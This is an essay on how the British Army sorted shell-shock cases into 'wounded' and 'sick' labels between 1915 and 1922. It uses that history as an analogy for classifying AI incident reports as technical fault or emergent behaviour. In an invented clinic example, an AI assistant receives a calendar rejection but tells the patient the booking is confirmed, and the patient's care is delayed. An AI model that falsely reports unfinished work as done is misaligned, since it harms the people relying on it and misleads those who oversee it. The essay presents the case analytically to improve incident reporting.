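# Wounded or Sick: What the British Army's Shell-Shock Labels Teach about Classifying AI Failures by Cause

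## The Army's rule and the question it raises for AI incident reports

Shell shock was the British name for nervous breakdown among soldiers during the First World War. Sufferers shook, stammered or fell mute, and some lost their sight, hearing or memory, often without a visible wound. Reid's *War Psychiatry and Shell Shock* (2019) puts the recorded cases among the British armies on the western front at more than 80,000. In late 1915 the Army Council, the Army's governing board, tried to sort these men under two labels, according to the Western Front Association's *Shell Shock* (2008). A breakdown counted as a wound, labelled shell shock (W), if an enemy shell had exploded near the man, and as sickness, labelled shell shock (S), if none had. Only the W label entitled him to a wound stripe, a badge for the sleeve, and possibly to a pension.

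Men under both labels had the same symptoms, so symptoms could not show which label applied. That depended on whether the man had been close to a bursting shell, which somebody had to have seen and written down. The Army told its medical officers to state this on each casualty form, but Smithsonian magazine's *The Shock of War* reports that officers at hard-pressed field stations usually left it out. The Army revised its labels and procedures in 1916 and again in 1917, but the distinction still depended on the explosion.

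Anyone who reports an AI failure may similarly have to decide whether it came from a technical fault that an engineer can find and verify, or from behaviour that the system learned in training and whose cause nobody can yet name. The two can look identical from outside, and the records that would distinguish them may not exist.

### Why doctors looked for a physical injury, and what Myers found

Artillery fire on the scale of 1914 was new. Smithsonian magazine reports that 432,000 shells were fired in five days of fighting on the Marne that September. Soldiers who had been near explosions reached medical stations plainly damaged but with no mark on them, and doctors drew the common-sense conclusion that the blast had shaken the brain inside the skull. They called this commotional shock, as distinct from emotional shock, a breakdown from fear or strain. Frederick Mott, a leading neuropathologist,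 lectured in London on concussion from the sudden compression of air. According to *Managing traumatic brain injury secondary to explosions*, other doctors then published similar cases, and these reports persuaded the Army Council to class shell shock as a battle wound.

The argument over shell shock partly repeated an older one in civilian medicine. Before the war, passengers and workmen in railway accidents had developed partial paralysis, headaches, dizziness and memory loss that did not seem to follow directly from the impact. Doctors named the condition "railway spine" and explained it by damage to the central nervous system, although, as Reid notes, some suspected that fright alone could produce it.

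The term "shell shock" entered the medical literature on 13 February 1915, when The Lancet published Charles Myers's *A Contribution to the Study of Shell Shock* (1915). The paper described three patients at a war hospital in Le Touquet, in northern France, where Myers, a Cambridge psychologist, had volunteered.

The first was a private of 20 who had been creeping under wire entanglements during a retreat when several shells burst around him. The shell in front cut away his haversack and bruised his side, and one behind felt to him "like a punch on the head". His sight blurred at once, his field of vision narrowed, and a week later he reported that he had lost taste and smell. The second, a corporal of 25, said a shell had blown in his trench and buried him for 18 hours. He remembered nothing more until he was in a dressing station. He saw indistinctly and could not smell peppermint or ether.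 The third, a private of 23, said a shell had blown him off a heap of bricks 15 feet high. He came to in a cellar with his clothes drenched and no idea how he had got there. His sight was poor, he could taste only very strong solutions, and his left nostril detected almost nothing.

The evidence that a shell was responsible varied widely between the three cases. An eyewitness to the young private's escape was in the same hospital and called it a sheer miracle. For the fall from the bricks, Myers gives only the patient's own account. Another patient, from the corporal's own regiment, contradicted the corporal's story. He believed the corporal could not have stayed in the trench for more than an hour after the burst, and said he had seen him climb out and report himself sick. A patient from a neighbouring regiment confirmed part of what the corporal said about the position of the trenches and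 dressing stations. Myers recovered some of the corporal's missing memories through hypnosis, but not how he had got from the trench to the dressing station, and left open how far his account could be trusted. Smithsonian magazine's retelling of the case gives the 18 hours as fact.

The symptoms were also puzzling. The shells had burst loudly, yet all three men had almost normal hearing, while their sight, smell and taste had suffered. One would expect a blast that injured the senses to injure the ears first. The corporal's eye tests showed a severely narrowed field of vision, but nobody saw him collide with anything when he walked, and he could box while convalescing. The man from the brick heap could at first read at six metres only what a normal eye reads at 24. With encouragement and weak lenses, which the examiner tried more or less at random, his sight improved nearly to normal.

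Myers took such signs to mean that the trouble was "functional", a loss of use without damage to the organ. He wrote that the cases' close relation to "hysteria", the period's diagnosis for such losses, appeared fairly certain. The University of Cambridge (2015), writing about the paper a century later, describes his view more firmly. It says he held that the cause was strictly psychological, while his opponents supposed that the blast had caused tiny haemorrhages in the brain or other hidden damage.

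All three men said they had been very close to exploding shells, so each would have had a claim to the W label under the rule of late 1915. Yet the doctor who examined them thought they resembled civilian patients who had never been near a shell. The W label recorded a man's exposure (the circumstances that could have caused his breakdown) but not the mechanism (the process that produced it).

### Incidents, technical faults and emergent behaviour

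An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. If harm was only possible, many reporting schemes classify the event as a hazard or a near miss, and laws set their own thresholds for both. An incident report describes which system was involved, what happened, who was harmed, and usually what the writer believes caused the event.

The people who write these reports do not all have the same evidence. The developer, the company that trained the model, holds the training records and can examine the model. The deployer, a business that has built the model into a product, may hold only that product's records. A regulator or outside investigator sees what the companies hand over. The editors of public incident databases often have only news stories. A database editor and a developer may therefore describe a cause in the same words but have very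 different evidence for it.

A technical fault is a specific defect in code, hardware, configuration, data or training set-up whose removal stops the failure or, if the defect acted during training, would have prevented it. A wrong server setting is a technical fault if correcting it ends the errors. If the errors continue, the setting may still be wrong, but it did not cause them.

Emergent behaviour needs a little more explanation. Programmers do not write out the conduct of a modern language model rule by rule. They set up a training process, which adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the model's output fits the examples and the feedback it receives. The model can come out of this process with habits that nobody specified. When a habit of this kind cannot be traced to one defective component, it is emergent behaviour. (Researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that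 appear abruptly as models grow larger, which is a separate matter.)

An invented example shows how alike the results can be. A clinic uses an AI assistant to book appointments. A patient asks for a scan on Tuesday and the assistant replies that the booking is confirmed. On Tuesday the clinic has no record of it, and the patient's illness gets worse during another three weeks of waiting.

Suppose first that the code connecting the assistant to the clinic's calendar mistakenly reports success even when the calendar has rejected the request. The assistant only passed on what it received. When an engineer corrects the code and repeats the request, the false confirmation does not come back, so the clinic had a technical fault.

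Now suppose the code is sound. The calendar rejected the request, and the assistant received the rejection but still told the patient that the booking was confirmed. Engineers repeat the request fifty times and get a false confirmation in four runs. They find nothing wrong in the code, the configuration or the training data they can examine. The model's tendency to report unfinished tasks as finished is emergent behaviour, because nobody asked for it and nobody can trace it to a defect.

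The patient read the same sentence on the screen either way. The calendar's reply to the assistant would have been the most useful evidence for an investigator. If the clinic's software did not keep that reply, whoever writes the report is in much the same position as an Army doctor with a blank space on the casualty form.

### How far the comparison holds

None of the historical works named above compares the Army's labels to AI incident reports. The usefulness of this analogy depends on how well its parts correspond.

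| The Army's rule | AI incident reporting | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy shell explodes near the man | A technical fault | Something definite that other people can confirm |
| A breakdown with no explosion nearby | Emergent behaviour | The same visible failure with no such thing to point to |
| The casualty form | The incident log, a record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions | Later decisions depend on what it contains |
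| The medical board, a panel of doctors that judged a man's condition | The investigator | Judgement after the event, from incomplete records |

The pairing of explosion with fault is the loosest of these. A man could stand near an explosion and break down for some other reason. The young private in Myers's paper had slept badly for two months before the shells burst, and the corporal had been taking large doses of whisky to get to sleep and had recent worries at home. But something counts as a technical fault only if removing it makes a difference to the failure. The explosion is more like a suspicious event in the log, such as a software update on the evening before the clinic's missed booking. A writer who names the update as the cause because of its timing makes the same inference as the Army, and may well be wrong.

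Breakdown without an explosion corresponds more closely to "emergent behaviour", and the similarity should worry anyone who drafts a form. The Army defined shell shock (S) by the absence of an explosion. That made it a residual category, a class assigned for lack of evidence for another class rather than on evidence of its own. "Emergent behaviour" can easily become a residual category too. At the clinic, a writer with no record of the calendar's reply might choose it because no fault had turned up, even though there could have been one.

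There are also three differences, and they affect nearly everything that a reporting rule can borrow from the Army's experience.

Engineers can often rerun and inspect an AI system, whereas nobody could repeat the explosion that buried the corporal, and Myers had to rely on hypnosis and the word of two other patients. An engineer who has kept the model version, the inputs and the state of the connected tools can repeat the failing request, change one element at a time and see whether the failure persists. This is a large advantage, but engineers don't always have it. Companies update and withdraw models, and a newer version is a different system. Most language models also generate text partly at random, so one clean run proves little. In the invented example, 46 of the 50 runs showed nothing wrong.

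The soldier was the injured party, whereas an AI system usually causes the injury. The Army's label settled what the state owed him, so the state had an interest in which label he got. As Smithsonian magazine points out, a man whose disorder was nervous and not physical did not warrant a wound stripe and, being unwounded, could go back to the front. In an AI report, the label affects who must answer for harm to somebody else. A developer might prefer to report a technical fault, because it can announce a repair and close the matter. It might equally prefer "emergent behaviour", if readers take the phrase to mean that nobody could have prevented the harm. The patient who missed the scan has no say in the label. The soldier was also a witness to his own case, if not always a reliable one. A model will produce an explanation of its conduct on request, but the explanation is further output from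 the system under investigation, so the investigator has to check it against the log.

Finally, emergent behaviour is as much a product of computation as a bug is. When the assistant confirmed a booking that did not exist, the hardware carried out every calculation correctly. "Technical" and "emergent" therefore need not exclude each other, and a later discovery can change how a case is classified. Suppose that a year after the incident the developer finds a batch of training examples in which reviewers had mistakenly marked unfinished tasks as complete, and that a model trained without the batch no longer gives false confirmations. Investigators now know of a technical fault behind the behaviour, but the incident itself has not changed. The Army's doctors had a related difficulty, since a shell that shook a man's brain could also terrify him, and he might be suffering from both. If a form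 offers "technical fault" and "emergent behaviour" as exclusive answers, a writer who has not finished looking for the cause must report one as though it had been found. The writer needs a separate "cause status" field to record whether the stated cause is verified, probable, suspected or undetermined.

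## How the Army sorted its cases, 1915 to 1922

Between 1915 and 1922 the British authorities drew up five tests for deciding when a nervous breakdown counted as a wound. The first required that a shell had burst near the man. In the next three, the Army still required an explosion but tried to get better proof of it. The last, which a War Office committee proposed after the war, required doctors to find signs of injury in the man's body.

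| Date | Class that counted as a wound | Requirement | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1915 | Shell shock (W) | An enemy shell had burst near the man | The doctors who reported the casualty |
| 1916 | "Wound", as the Director General defined it | Shock to the nervous system from a bursting shell, even with no visible injury | The same |
| November 1916 | "Effects of explosion (wound)" | Direct contact with one specific explosion | The same |
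| June 1917 | Shell shock (wounded), after a period as NYDN | A specialist's examination and confirmation from the man's unit | A special hospital |
| 1922 (proposal only) | Concussion or commotion | Loss of consciousness and evidence of organic injury | A board of experts, in doubtful cases |

### When the labels began

The Western Front Association dates the W and S labels to late 1915 and says the Army Council was following recommendations from Charles Myers. Other accounts give 1916. The confusion comes largely from the wording that historians quote for the order, under which a case "due to the enemy" takes the letter W, and the man may rank as wounded and wear a wound stripe on his arm.

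No wound stripe existed in 1915, so an order from that year could hardly have promised one. According to Hansard (1916), the official record of parliamentary debates, the War Office minister Henry Forster told MPs on 13 July 1916 that an Army Order of 6 July had set out this badge for wounded men.

The separation of wounded from sick seems to be older than the stripe. In a forum discussion of wound stripes by David B (2013) and others, one contributor points to the war diary of the 12th Rifle Brigade, which lists men as "Wounded (Shell Shock)" from February 1916. In a thread that Orpheus (2023) opened to trace Private Albert Green of the Cheshire Regiment, another researcher found Green listed as wounded by shell shock in a published casualty list of May 1916. Both entries are earlier than July. Forum posts are weak sources, but these refer to particular documents that anyone can look up.

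The quoted wording probably comes from Myers's memoir, *Shell Shock in France 1914-18*, which he based on a war diary and published in 1940. Many readers now meet it through Ben Shephard's history *A War of Nerves* (2000). Writing a quarter of a century later, Myers could easily have combined an instruction from 1915 with a privilege that the Army added in 1916. Alternatively, the order itself may be later than July 1916, and someone has since given it too early a date. Only the original text would settle the matter. Until it is found, late 1915 is the better date for the two labels, and 6 July 1916 is the earliest date on which a man could have received a stripe for being labelled W.

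Even in July 1916 it was unclear whether shell shock qualified for the stripes given to the wounded. An MP asked Forster whether men invalided home with shell shock, rheumatism, pneumonia or trench fever would receive them. Forster replied that there would be no badge for sickness. Pressed on what counted as sickness, he said, "I do not know about shell-shock, but the others obviously are sickness."

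In 1916 Sir Arthur Sloggett, Director General of the Army's medical services in France, defined a wound as an injury "caused by or arising from the enemy" (quoted by a contributor to David B's thread). This included shock to the nervous system from a bursting shell and the effects of poison gas, even if neither left a visible mark. Only men who had appeared as "wounded" in the casualty lists received the stripe, so one word on a casualty report could decide whether a man got it. An Army Council Instruction of 3 November 1916 also classed shell shock and gassing as wounds.

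"Shock to the nervous system" could mean concussion or terror. That same November, Sloggett authorised two narrower classes, neither of which used the words "shell shock". "Effects of explosion (wound)" was for men who could not carry on after direct contact with "a specific explosion" that had left no visible wound. "Nervousness" was for men who mainly had symptoms of anxiety.

A doctor now had to find one explosion to blame, and many men's histories did not contain one that stood out. The Big Note's *War-Neurasthenia* (2022) reproduces case notes from a study of patients at 4 Stationary Hospital, at Arques in northern France. The notes date from 1917, but they show the difficulty. Two weeks earlier, a shell had fallen in the trench bay next to Private M., aged 22, alarming him but not knocking him down. After four more days under fire, he became shaky and ran about the trench. Nine months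 earlier, an explosion had destroyed Pioneer L.'s billet, blown him out of bed and killed his mate. He had a further shock or two after that, but none just before his latest illness. Gunner P. had been thrown across a trench only six days before, but the study lists him among the gradual breakdowns because his nerve had been failing since the Somme. Sloggett's wording does not make clear how near or how recent the explosion had to be.

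### The missing note from the front

The regimental medical officer, the doctor attached to a fighting unit, was responsible for recording an explosion. NZETC's *The New Zealand Medical Service in the Great War 1914-1918*, an official history in a New Zealand digital library, reproduces field instructions from 1917 that allowed only this officer, or an orderly under his direction, to fill in the "tally ticket" that gave a casualty's diagnosis. The officer had to sign every ticket himself. If the man had an injury other than a wound, the ticket had to state whether it was a battle casualty or an accident.

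Medical officers had understandable reasons for leaving the explosion out. During an attack they had bleeding men to treat. They had usually not seen the explosion themselves, so they needed a witness, but the patient's companions might be dead, wounded or still fighting, and the patient was meanwhile being moved away from the front.

Harold Wiltshire, a London physician, assessed nervous cases at a general hospital in Rouen until August 1915. According to Dunlop's summary in *Neurasthenia and Shell Shock*, he complained in The Lancet in June 1916 that medical notes rarely travelled with patients, and that memory loss made their own histories doubtful. The Big Note reports that even at Arques, much nearer the fighting, doctors generally first saw a man two or more days after his symptoms began. Crisp, in *Shell Concussion, "Shell Shock" and Allied Conditions*, a thesis by an Army medical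 captain, says that early in the war the Army had neither the time nor the "machinery" to deal with such cases. It discharged quite a number of them as unfit, and others reached special hospitals under descriptions as different as "having lost his senses" and "sclerosis of the cord".

Wiltshire's figures give some idea of how the W rule would have divided a group of patients. He had 150 cases and could get no clear history for eight of them. Of the other 142, 52 (37 per cent) had been near a bursting shell or had been knocked over or buried by an explosion. That count rests largely on the men's own accounts.

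The Army's own split was a little different. Doctors classified half of the cases as wounds during heavy fighting and 40 per cent in quieter periods, and the rest as sickness. These figures come from the official medical history, *Diseases of the War*, as cited by a contributor to Orpheus's thread.

Heavy fighting may have produced more W cases entirely because more shells fell. But doctors also had less time to check patients' accounts during a battle, and accepting those accounts unchecked would also have produced more W cases. The percentages do not show how much each effect contributed. When a space on the form was blank, one doctor might write S because nobody had recorded an explosion, while another might write W because nobody could contradict the patient who described one.

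### The ban of 1917

In June 1917 the Army stopped front-line doctors from making the decision at all. The field instructions that NZETC reproduces list four expressions: shell shock, shell concussion, neurasthenia (the period's word for nervous exhaustion) and "inability to stand shell fire". Medical officers were "not to" use them "under any circumstances". They had to write NYDN instead. (These instructions explain the last letter as "non-effective", but the usual expansion, and the one the Army used for its hospitals, was "nervous".)

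The regimental medical officer still had to collect evidence. He questioned the man's immediate companions about how the condition had arisen, and in particular whether the man had been buried or too close to an explosion. He noted the man's physical state, added his own opinion, and sent the report in a closed cover to the next medical unit. He was to keep his opinion from the patient and treat him with "an air of optimism and encouragement". For suspected mental illness, a parallel instruction called for a confidential report with separate parts for the doctor's observations, other people's observations and the doctor's opinion. The report went in an envelope that the patient was not to be given to carry.

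The man then went to a special hospital. According to *War Neuroses* (Terhune, 1918), an article by an American Army doctor, the British did not use the name "shell shock" until specialists had examined the patient and his unit had verified his account of how the illness began. Finally, under an order of 31 July 1917, which NZETC also reproduces, a unit could report a man as "shell shock (wounded)" only after the Deputy Adjutant-General's office at the base, which received units' casualty returns, had told it to do so.

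That July order, General Routine Order 2485, refers back to an earlier one, number 2384, which historians date to June. The July order and the field instructions do not include the earlier order's day of issue, often given as 7 June. They also do not mention Army Form W.3436, commonly described as the form on which a special hospital asked a man's commanding officer about the explosion. Both details need checking against the text of order 2384 before anyone relies on them.

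A soldier's service record in the forum thread *hospital stay for neurasthenia decoding records* seems to show the result of such an inquiry. The entry reads "Classified Neurasthenia" and is dated 29 August 1917. It gives No. 4 Stationary Hospital as the authority, so a later reader could see who had decided the case.

The new procedure helped by gathering witnesses' accounts while they were fresh and giving the decision to people with time and training. But a man was still classed as "wounded" only if others confirmed the explosion, and that confirmation had to come from a unit that might be in the middle of a battle.

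That was probably hard, given how many men arrived. *Shell Shock* (2007), an outcome study by Edgar Jones, Adam Thomas and Stephen Ironside, draws on the admission and discharge books of 4 Stationary Hospital. The hospital housed one of four centres for NYDN cases that Sloggett had approved in December 1916, after the losses on the Somme. Between 2 January and 9 November 1917 it admitted 3,580 men with shell shock or neurasthenia. It took in 106 in January, 80 in February and 113 in March, but 1,135 in June, when the Second Army attacked Messines Ridge. On 31 July, the first day of a major attack at Ypres, more than 600 men arrived from a single town.

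The wartime study that The Big Note summarises gives a larger total, 4,700 patients over nine months. The two counts may differ in scope. Of the 1,300 patients whom the hospital's doctors examined closely, 354 also had another disease, such as bronchitis or rheumatism, and the admission books may have listed such men under that disease.

### What the label decided

The wound stripe was the most visible consequence. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Sir Clement Kinloch-Cooke asked whether a man who had fought in six engagements and come home with trench fever was to have no recognition. Forster answered that the stripe did not depend on gallantry "but on the bad luck of being wounded". Sick men could receive a different badge, the Silver War Badge, which the Army issued from September 1916 to men it had discharged because of wounds or sickness.

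A breakdown classed as sickness also left a man's courage open to question, whereas a W on his record at least attributed his condition to the enemy. Cowardice was a military crime punishable by death, and some experts did not believe they could tell it from illness. The National Archives' *War office report on 'Shell shock'* quotes Edward Mapother, a psychiatrist who told the postwar committee he was "not prepared to draw a distinction between cowardice and 'shell-shock'". The committee concluded that a man might be unable to control what looked like cowardice.

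The claim that S meant no pension, common in accounts of the labels, is too strong. By the end of 1918 the government had awarded 32,000 pensions for shell shock. If doctors classed 40 to 50 per cent of the roughly 80,000 recorded cases as wounds, there were between 32,000 and 40,000 W men, so in principle every pension could have gone to one of them. But almost all of the W men would then have needed a pension, and many of them recovered or went back to work in the Army. Private Green had several entries for shell shock as a wound, yet the researchers in Orpheus's thread could find no pension card for him.

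By 1939 about 120,000 former servicemen had received a final award for psychiatric disability or were still drawing a pension for one. That is three times the highest estimate of W men. Some of these veterans fell ill after the war or served on other fronts, but the total makes it even harder to defend the claim that only the wounded could qualify.

The Army had also pensioned men without wounds long before 1914. Jones and Wessely's *The Origins of British Military Psychiatry Before the First World War* describes Sergeant Charles Dawes, who came back from the Crimea and India with exhaustion, tremor and painful joints, and received a permanent pension for "debility" in 1872. Other men were pensioned for "palpitation" after campaigns in Afghanistan, Egypt and the Sudan. *The WFA Pension Ledger Study*, by the Western Front Association, covers First World War claims for tuberculosis, debility,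 neurasthenia and hysteria as well as shell shock. These were claims rather than awards, but men evidently thought a sickness was worth claiming for.

A man with W on his record probably had an easier claim to argue, because the Army had already accepted that the enemy had injured him. If his record said S, he had to show that his service had caused the illness, and an official could reply that the man had been nervous before he enlisted. Copp and Humphries (2010), in *Combat Stress in the 20th Century*, write that governments across the Commonwealth employed doctors who used this idea of predisposition to reject or reduce claims.

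A man labelled W could still be sent back to the front. In July 1916 Green spent three days at a rest station with concussion from a shell, then rejoined his battalion. He was in hospital again in August with eye and skin complaints. In September, 11 days after he returned to his unit, another shell buried him. He spent 12 days with medical units and then went back again. The contributor who cites the official history thinks the label made little difference to treatment.

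At Arques the outcome depended more on how well a man recovered, and on how many beds the next offensive would need. Jones, Thomas and Ironside found that 606 of the 3,580 patients (16.9 per cent) went straight back to duty with their units, and another 700 went to jobs at the base. Convalescent camps took 1,257, other hospitals in France 687, and ambulance trains to the base 286. The books do not record what happened to the other 44. In the text of their paper they give the share returned to their units as 19.6 per cent, but by their table that is the share who went to base duties.

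### The Army's reasons and its critics

The Army's most pressing reason for a strict rule was the loss of men. According to a passage from the official history quoted in Orpheus's thread, several thousand soldiers left the battle zone with nervous disorders in the first weeks of the Somme, and many of them went to England. The history describes two stretcher-bearers who were tired and dispirited but had not been wounded or blown over by a shell. They happened to be caught up in the evacuations, and within a week one of them wrote back from a special hospital for shell shock with blue blinds and matching wallpaper. Thomas Salmon, a psychiatrist whom the US Army sent to study the problem, reported in *Mental Diseases and War Neuroses* (1917) that shell shock accounted for one in seven of the British Army's discharges for disability.

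Salmon also found that people used the name "shell shock" for almost any nervous symptom in a soldier who had been under shell fire, and even for general paresis, a brain disease caused by syphilis. Nervous cases made up a fairly small share of battle casualties, but they worried military leaders because medical officers thought such cases damaged morale and discipline "in a special way", according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

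Many officers also worried about malingering. They doubted that anyone could tell mild nervous illness from a lack of courage, and according to the official history, they feared that special centres would open a "flood-gate". Terhune thought this was a real risk, because many men at the front had mild symptoms that a shirker could easily exaggerate. Crisp accepted that some men faked illness, but described doctors making "a definite stand" for the others against soldiers who saw only "funk" and wanted severe punishment.

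Direct evidence of shamming is hard to find in the records. At Arques, 182 men broke down in their twelfth month in France, compared with 80 in the eleventh and 65 in the thirteenth, and there was another peak at 24 months. Jones, Thomas and Ironside suggest that some men reported sick because they felt they had served their time. But the numbers also jump at 6, 18 and 30 months, as they would if soldiers or clerks rounded lengths of service to the nearest half-year. The peaks may therefore be due more to rounding than to when the men broke down.

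Doctors also believed that the term "shell shock" made patients worse. When men at the special centres were asked what was wrong, they almost always answered "Shell shock, sir". The official history says they thought of it as an incurable disease, as definite as scarlet fever. Many improved once a doctor explained that exploding shells had not damaged their nerves. Terhune held that the diagnosis had even increased the number of cases. The authorities also wanted to keep the disorder out of the newspapers, and in November 1917 they refused Myers permission to publish a paper on it in the British Medical Journal.

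These reports deserve some weight because several doctors who saw many patients agreed, but they are still impressions. The special centres also gave men rest, hot food and a promise of recovery, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from avoiding the label.

The centres also saved less manpower than their doctors claimed. William Brown, who ran the Fourth Army's centre, reported that 70 per cent of his patients returned to fighting units, and 91 per cent during one offensive. The figure at Arques was only 16.9 per cent. The centres may have received different kinds of patients, and some of the men in convalescent camps may have fought again later. Still, Jones, Thomas and Ironside conclude that the centre at Arques mostly kept men in the Army by moving them into support work.

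The contributor to Orpheus's thread says that medical staff thought the W and S distinction disreputable and believed its main purpose was to limit pensions, but he cites no document for this. An Army that cared only about pensions would have had little reason to create a wound class for men without visible wounds, or to widen it in 1916 to cover any shock to the nervous system from a shell. A wish to save money fits the narrower rules of 1917 and 1922 better, although the need for manpower could explain those of 1917 just as well.

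### The committee's rules of 1922

In August 1920 the Army Council appointed a committee, largely of military and naval doctors, to establish what the war had taught about shell shock. It heard evidence from doctors, lawyers and soldiers, including men who had broken down themselves. *The Report of the War Office Committee on "Shell-Shock"* (1922), a summary in a hospital journal, reports that the committee called the name "a gross and costly misnomer". It wanted the Army to replace the term with ordinary medical ones. It also advised against NYDN, because such abbreviations were "liable to become catchwords" and harm the patients given them.

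The committee proposed three rules for casualties, which the National Archives prints. Concussion or commotion would count as a battle casualty if the man had lost consciousness and there was evidence of organic injury to his central nervous system or the organs next to it. The committee gave a burst eardrum as an example. No psychological breakdown would count, "even when attributed to a shell explosion". In doubtful cases a board of expert medical officers would decide, after observing the man in a neurological hospital.

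The case notes from Arques show how much stricter this was. The Big Note gives short histories of 12 men whose breakdowns came on suddenly. By their own accounts, shells or mines had knocked out, buried or thrown all of them, so each had a claim to the W label of 1915. Two of the 12 had definitely stayed conscious and would have failed the committee's first condition. The notes record no organic injuries, although one man was deaf with ringing in his head, and an examination of his eardrums might have settled his case. The others might all have moved from wounded to sick only because the criteria had changed.

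The committee's rules reduced the old system's dependence on hurried notes from the trenches. A doctor could look for a burst eardrum in hospital, though he might still need a witness to confirm that the man had been unconscious. However, sickness remained the category for any case that could not be shown to be a wound. A man would now be classed as sick because nobody could find a physical injury, rather than because nobody could confirm an explosion.

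The committee could not say how many soldiers the new rules would have affected. It had wanted tables of shell-shock cases by type but could not get them. Some of the records had been lost during the war, and a senior general advised that finding others in the War Office archives would take a prohibitive amount of labour. Estimates of the number of sufferers still vary widely. The National Archives says there were probably more than 250,000, about three times the number of cases recorded for the western front.

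The surviving admission books also have gaps. Jones, Thomas and Ironside could not count officers, because the books of the two hospitals that treated them no longer exist. They also note that the Army sometimes sent an officer home with a physical diagnosis to protect his battalion's honour, which kept him out of the shell-shock figures. The 1917 ban on front-line doctors writing "shell shock" would have had a similar effect on a larger scale, reducing recorded cases even if just as many men were breaking down.

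## Whether physical and psychological injury could be told apart

A count of shell-shock cases could be no more reliable than the diagnoses behind it, and when the war ended doctors still disagreed about what they had been diagnosing. *A Final Contribution to the Study of Shell Shock* (Myers, 1919) listed the difference between commotional and emotional shock among the questions that needed investigation. Some of Myers's colleagues thought the two produced different symptoms. Others insisted it made no difference whether a shell had buried a man or he had watched his best friend die.

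Few doctors thought shell shock was wholly physical or wholly psychological. In *Shell-shock in First World War Britain*, a doctoral thesis on the wartime medical literature, Loughran argues that historians have divided the theories too neatly into physical and psychological, and that physical theories were never as prominent as people have assumed.

### What Mott saw in two brains

Mott needed to explain how an explosion could kill or disable a man without leaving a mark on him. In December 1917 he published *The Microscopic Examination of the Brains of Two Men*. Its abstract, *Examination of Brains in Shell-shock without Visible External Injury*, appeared the following spring (1918) and gives two possible mechanisms. The sudden rise in air pressure might pass through the fluid around the brain and spinal cord and jar the nerve cells, especially those near the centres for breathing and heartbeat.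 The drop in pressure that followed might also release gas bubbles into the blood, much as happens when a diver surfaces too fast.

Both men had died without a visible injury. Under the microscope, Mott saw tiny haemorrhages almost everywhere just beneath the surface of the brain. Deeper down, blood had leaked into the sheaths of the veins. Healthy nerve cells contain granules that take up a dye. In the men's small nerve cells this material had almost disappeared, and in some larger ones the granules were smaller and further apart than normal. Mott took this to mean that the cells were partly exhausted. He found none of the pinpoint bleeding that gas poisoning causes, which was evidence against carbon monoxide from the shell, another suspected cause at the time.

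Mott's two cases were enough to show that a man without a wound could have a damaged brain. But they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of men who survived. Mott thought such damage explained why some survivors' symptoms lasted, which he inferred from the brains of men who had died. Nerve cells can also lose their granules through fever, exhaustion, lack of oxygen or decay after death, so tying the changes to blast would require comparison with the brains of soldiers who had gone just as long without sleep and then died of something else. Doctors also could not tell from a microscope slide whether a pressure wave or a fall against the side of a trench had caused the changes.

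Mott did not apply the theory to most patients. He thought the vast majority of cases owed more to emotion than to commotion and arose in men born with a nervous temperament, though emotional and commotional shock could occur together. (The abstract describes the vast majority of "fatal" cases this way, which is almost certainly a misprint for "non-fatal".) The French doctor Léri, whom Mott quoted, believed that true commotion occurred only within about ten metres of a large shell.

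### Men who had been near no explosion

The best evidence for a psychological cause came from the many patients Myers saw in 1915 and 1916 who had the usual symptoms of shell shock but had been nowhere near an explosion. The symptoms therefore did not require a blast. Myers (1916), in *Contributions to the Study of Shell Shock*, attributed such disorders to a "functional inhibition", usually set off by intense fear or horror. He added that this inhibition could occasionally occur in a man who lost consciousness too quickly to feel the fear. A psychological injury without any felt emotion is hard to distinguish from a physical one.

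In his 1919 paper, Myers also said that stupor, over-sensitivity to touch or pain, and spasmodic movements were more common in men whom an explosion had buried, knocked over or lifted into the air than in men whose disorder was purely mental in origin. He gave no figures and wanted other doctors to check. Even if they had confirmed the difference, it would not have settled an individual diagnosis, because men in either group could have these symptoms.

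Captain F. Dillon, an Army doctor, had fewer doubts and rejected both a physical explanation and a mixed one. *The Nature of Shell Shock* (1919), a summary of an article he published in September 1918, gives his four reasons.

He pointed to the lack of direct evidence for organic damage. Most patients showed no such evidence, but doctors had little chance of finding it in a living man. Mott did find damage when he examined two brains under a microscope.

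Dillon also noted that symptoms changed and disappeared suddenly. If a mute man begins to speak again within minutes, the blast cannot have destroyed the part of his brain needed for speech. This is a good argument against permanent destruction, but it does not rule out a temporary physical disturbance. Epileptic fits are physical and they pass, as the effects of concussion usually do. *Exploring the Convergence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* (2009), a review of research on soldiers who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, reports that lingering symptoms normally fade over days to weeks.

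Dillon argued that the symptoms were psychological in origin because psychological treatment cured or relieved them. He said the advanced centres made 70 per cent of men fit for duty, but the admission books at Arques cast doubt on that figure. Even when men did recover after treatment, rest may have helped them more than the treatment did. Myers observed that almost every recommended treatment helped somebody, and that enthusiasts had shown him "marked" improvements that an impartial observer could barely see. He wanted controlled trials, such as one in which doctors would urge half the patients to restrain their emotions and the other half to express them.

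Dillon's last argument, the strongest of the four, was that men with no exposure to anything that could damage the brain had precisely similar symptoms. This shows that fear or strain was enough to cause the symptoms in some men, but not what caused them in the others. The French researchers Mairet and Pieron (1919), in *Subjective Sequelae in Cases of Brain Wounds and the Commotional Syndrome*, used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They reported that men with severe head wounds and shocked men with no wound had the same gaps in memory and the same difficulty in paying attention, and concluded that the shock to the whole brain was responsible. Many patients resembled both the unexposed men and the men with head wounds, so similar symptoms could not establish whether a patient's injury was psychological or physical.

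Dillon himself could not do without mixed cases. The last of his five classes of patient included men with both neurological and psychological symptoms.

### Reflexes as a test

Some neurologists hoped to find a bodily sign that would distinguish physical from psychological injury. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski held that suggestion could produce only symptoms that a person could imitate at will. Nobody can sweat from one hand or change a reflex on purpose, so Babinski attributed such signs to a reflex disturbance rather than to suggestion.

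Myers had seen too many exceptions. Some functional patients kept a limb contracted during sleep and even in the first stages of chloroform anaesthesia. Their knee-jerks could be as exaggerated as those of people with disseminated sclerosis, an organic disease. When a doctor strokes the sole of the foot, a healthy adult's toes normally curl down. Toes that turn up are a classic sign of damage to the nerve pathway from the brain. Myers had seen toes turn up temporarily in functional cases, especially after burial. A colleague told him of a patient whose toes turned up when hypnosis revived terrifying memories of the trenches. That is a single second-hand case, but if the observation was right, emotion alone could produce this sign of organic injury.

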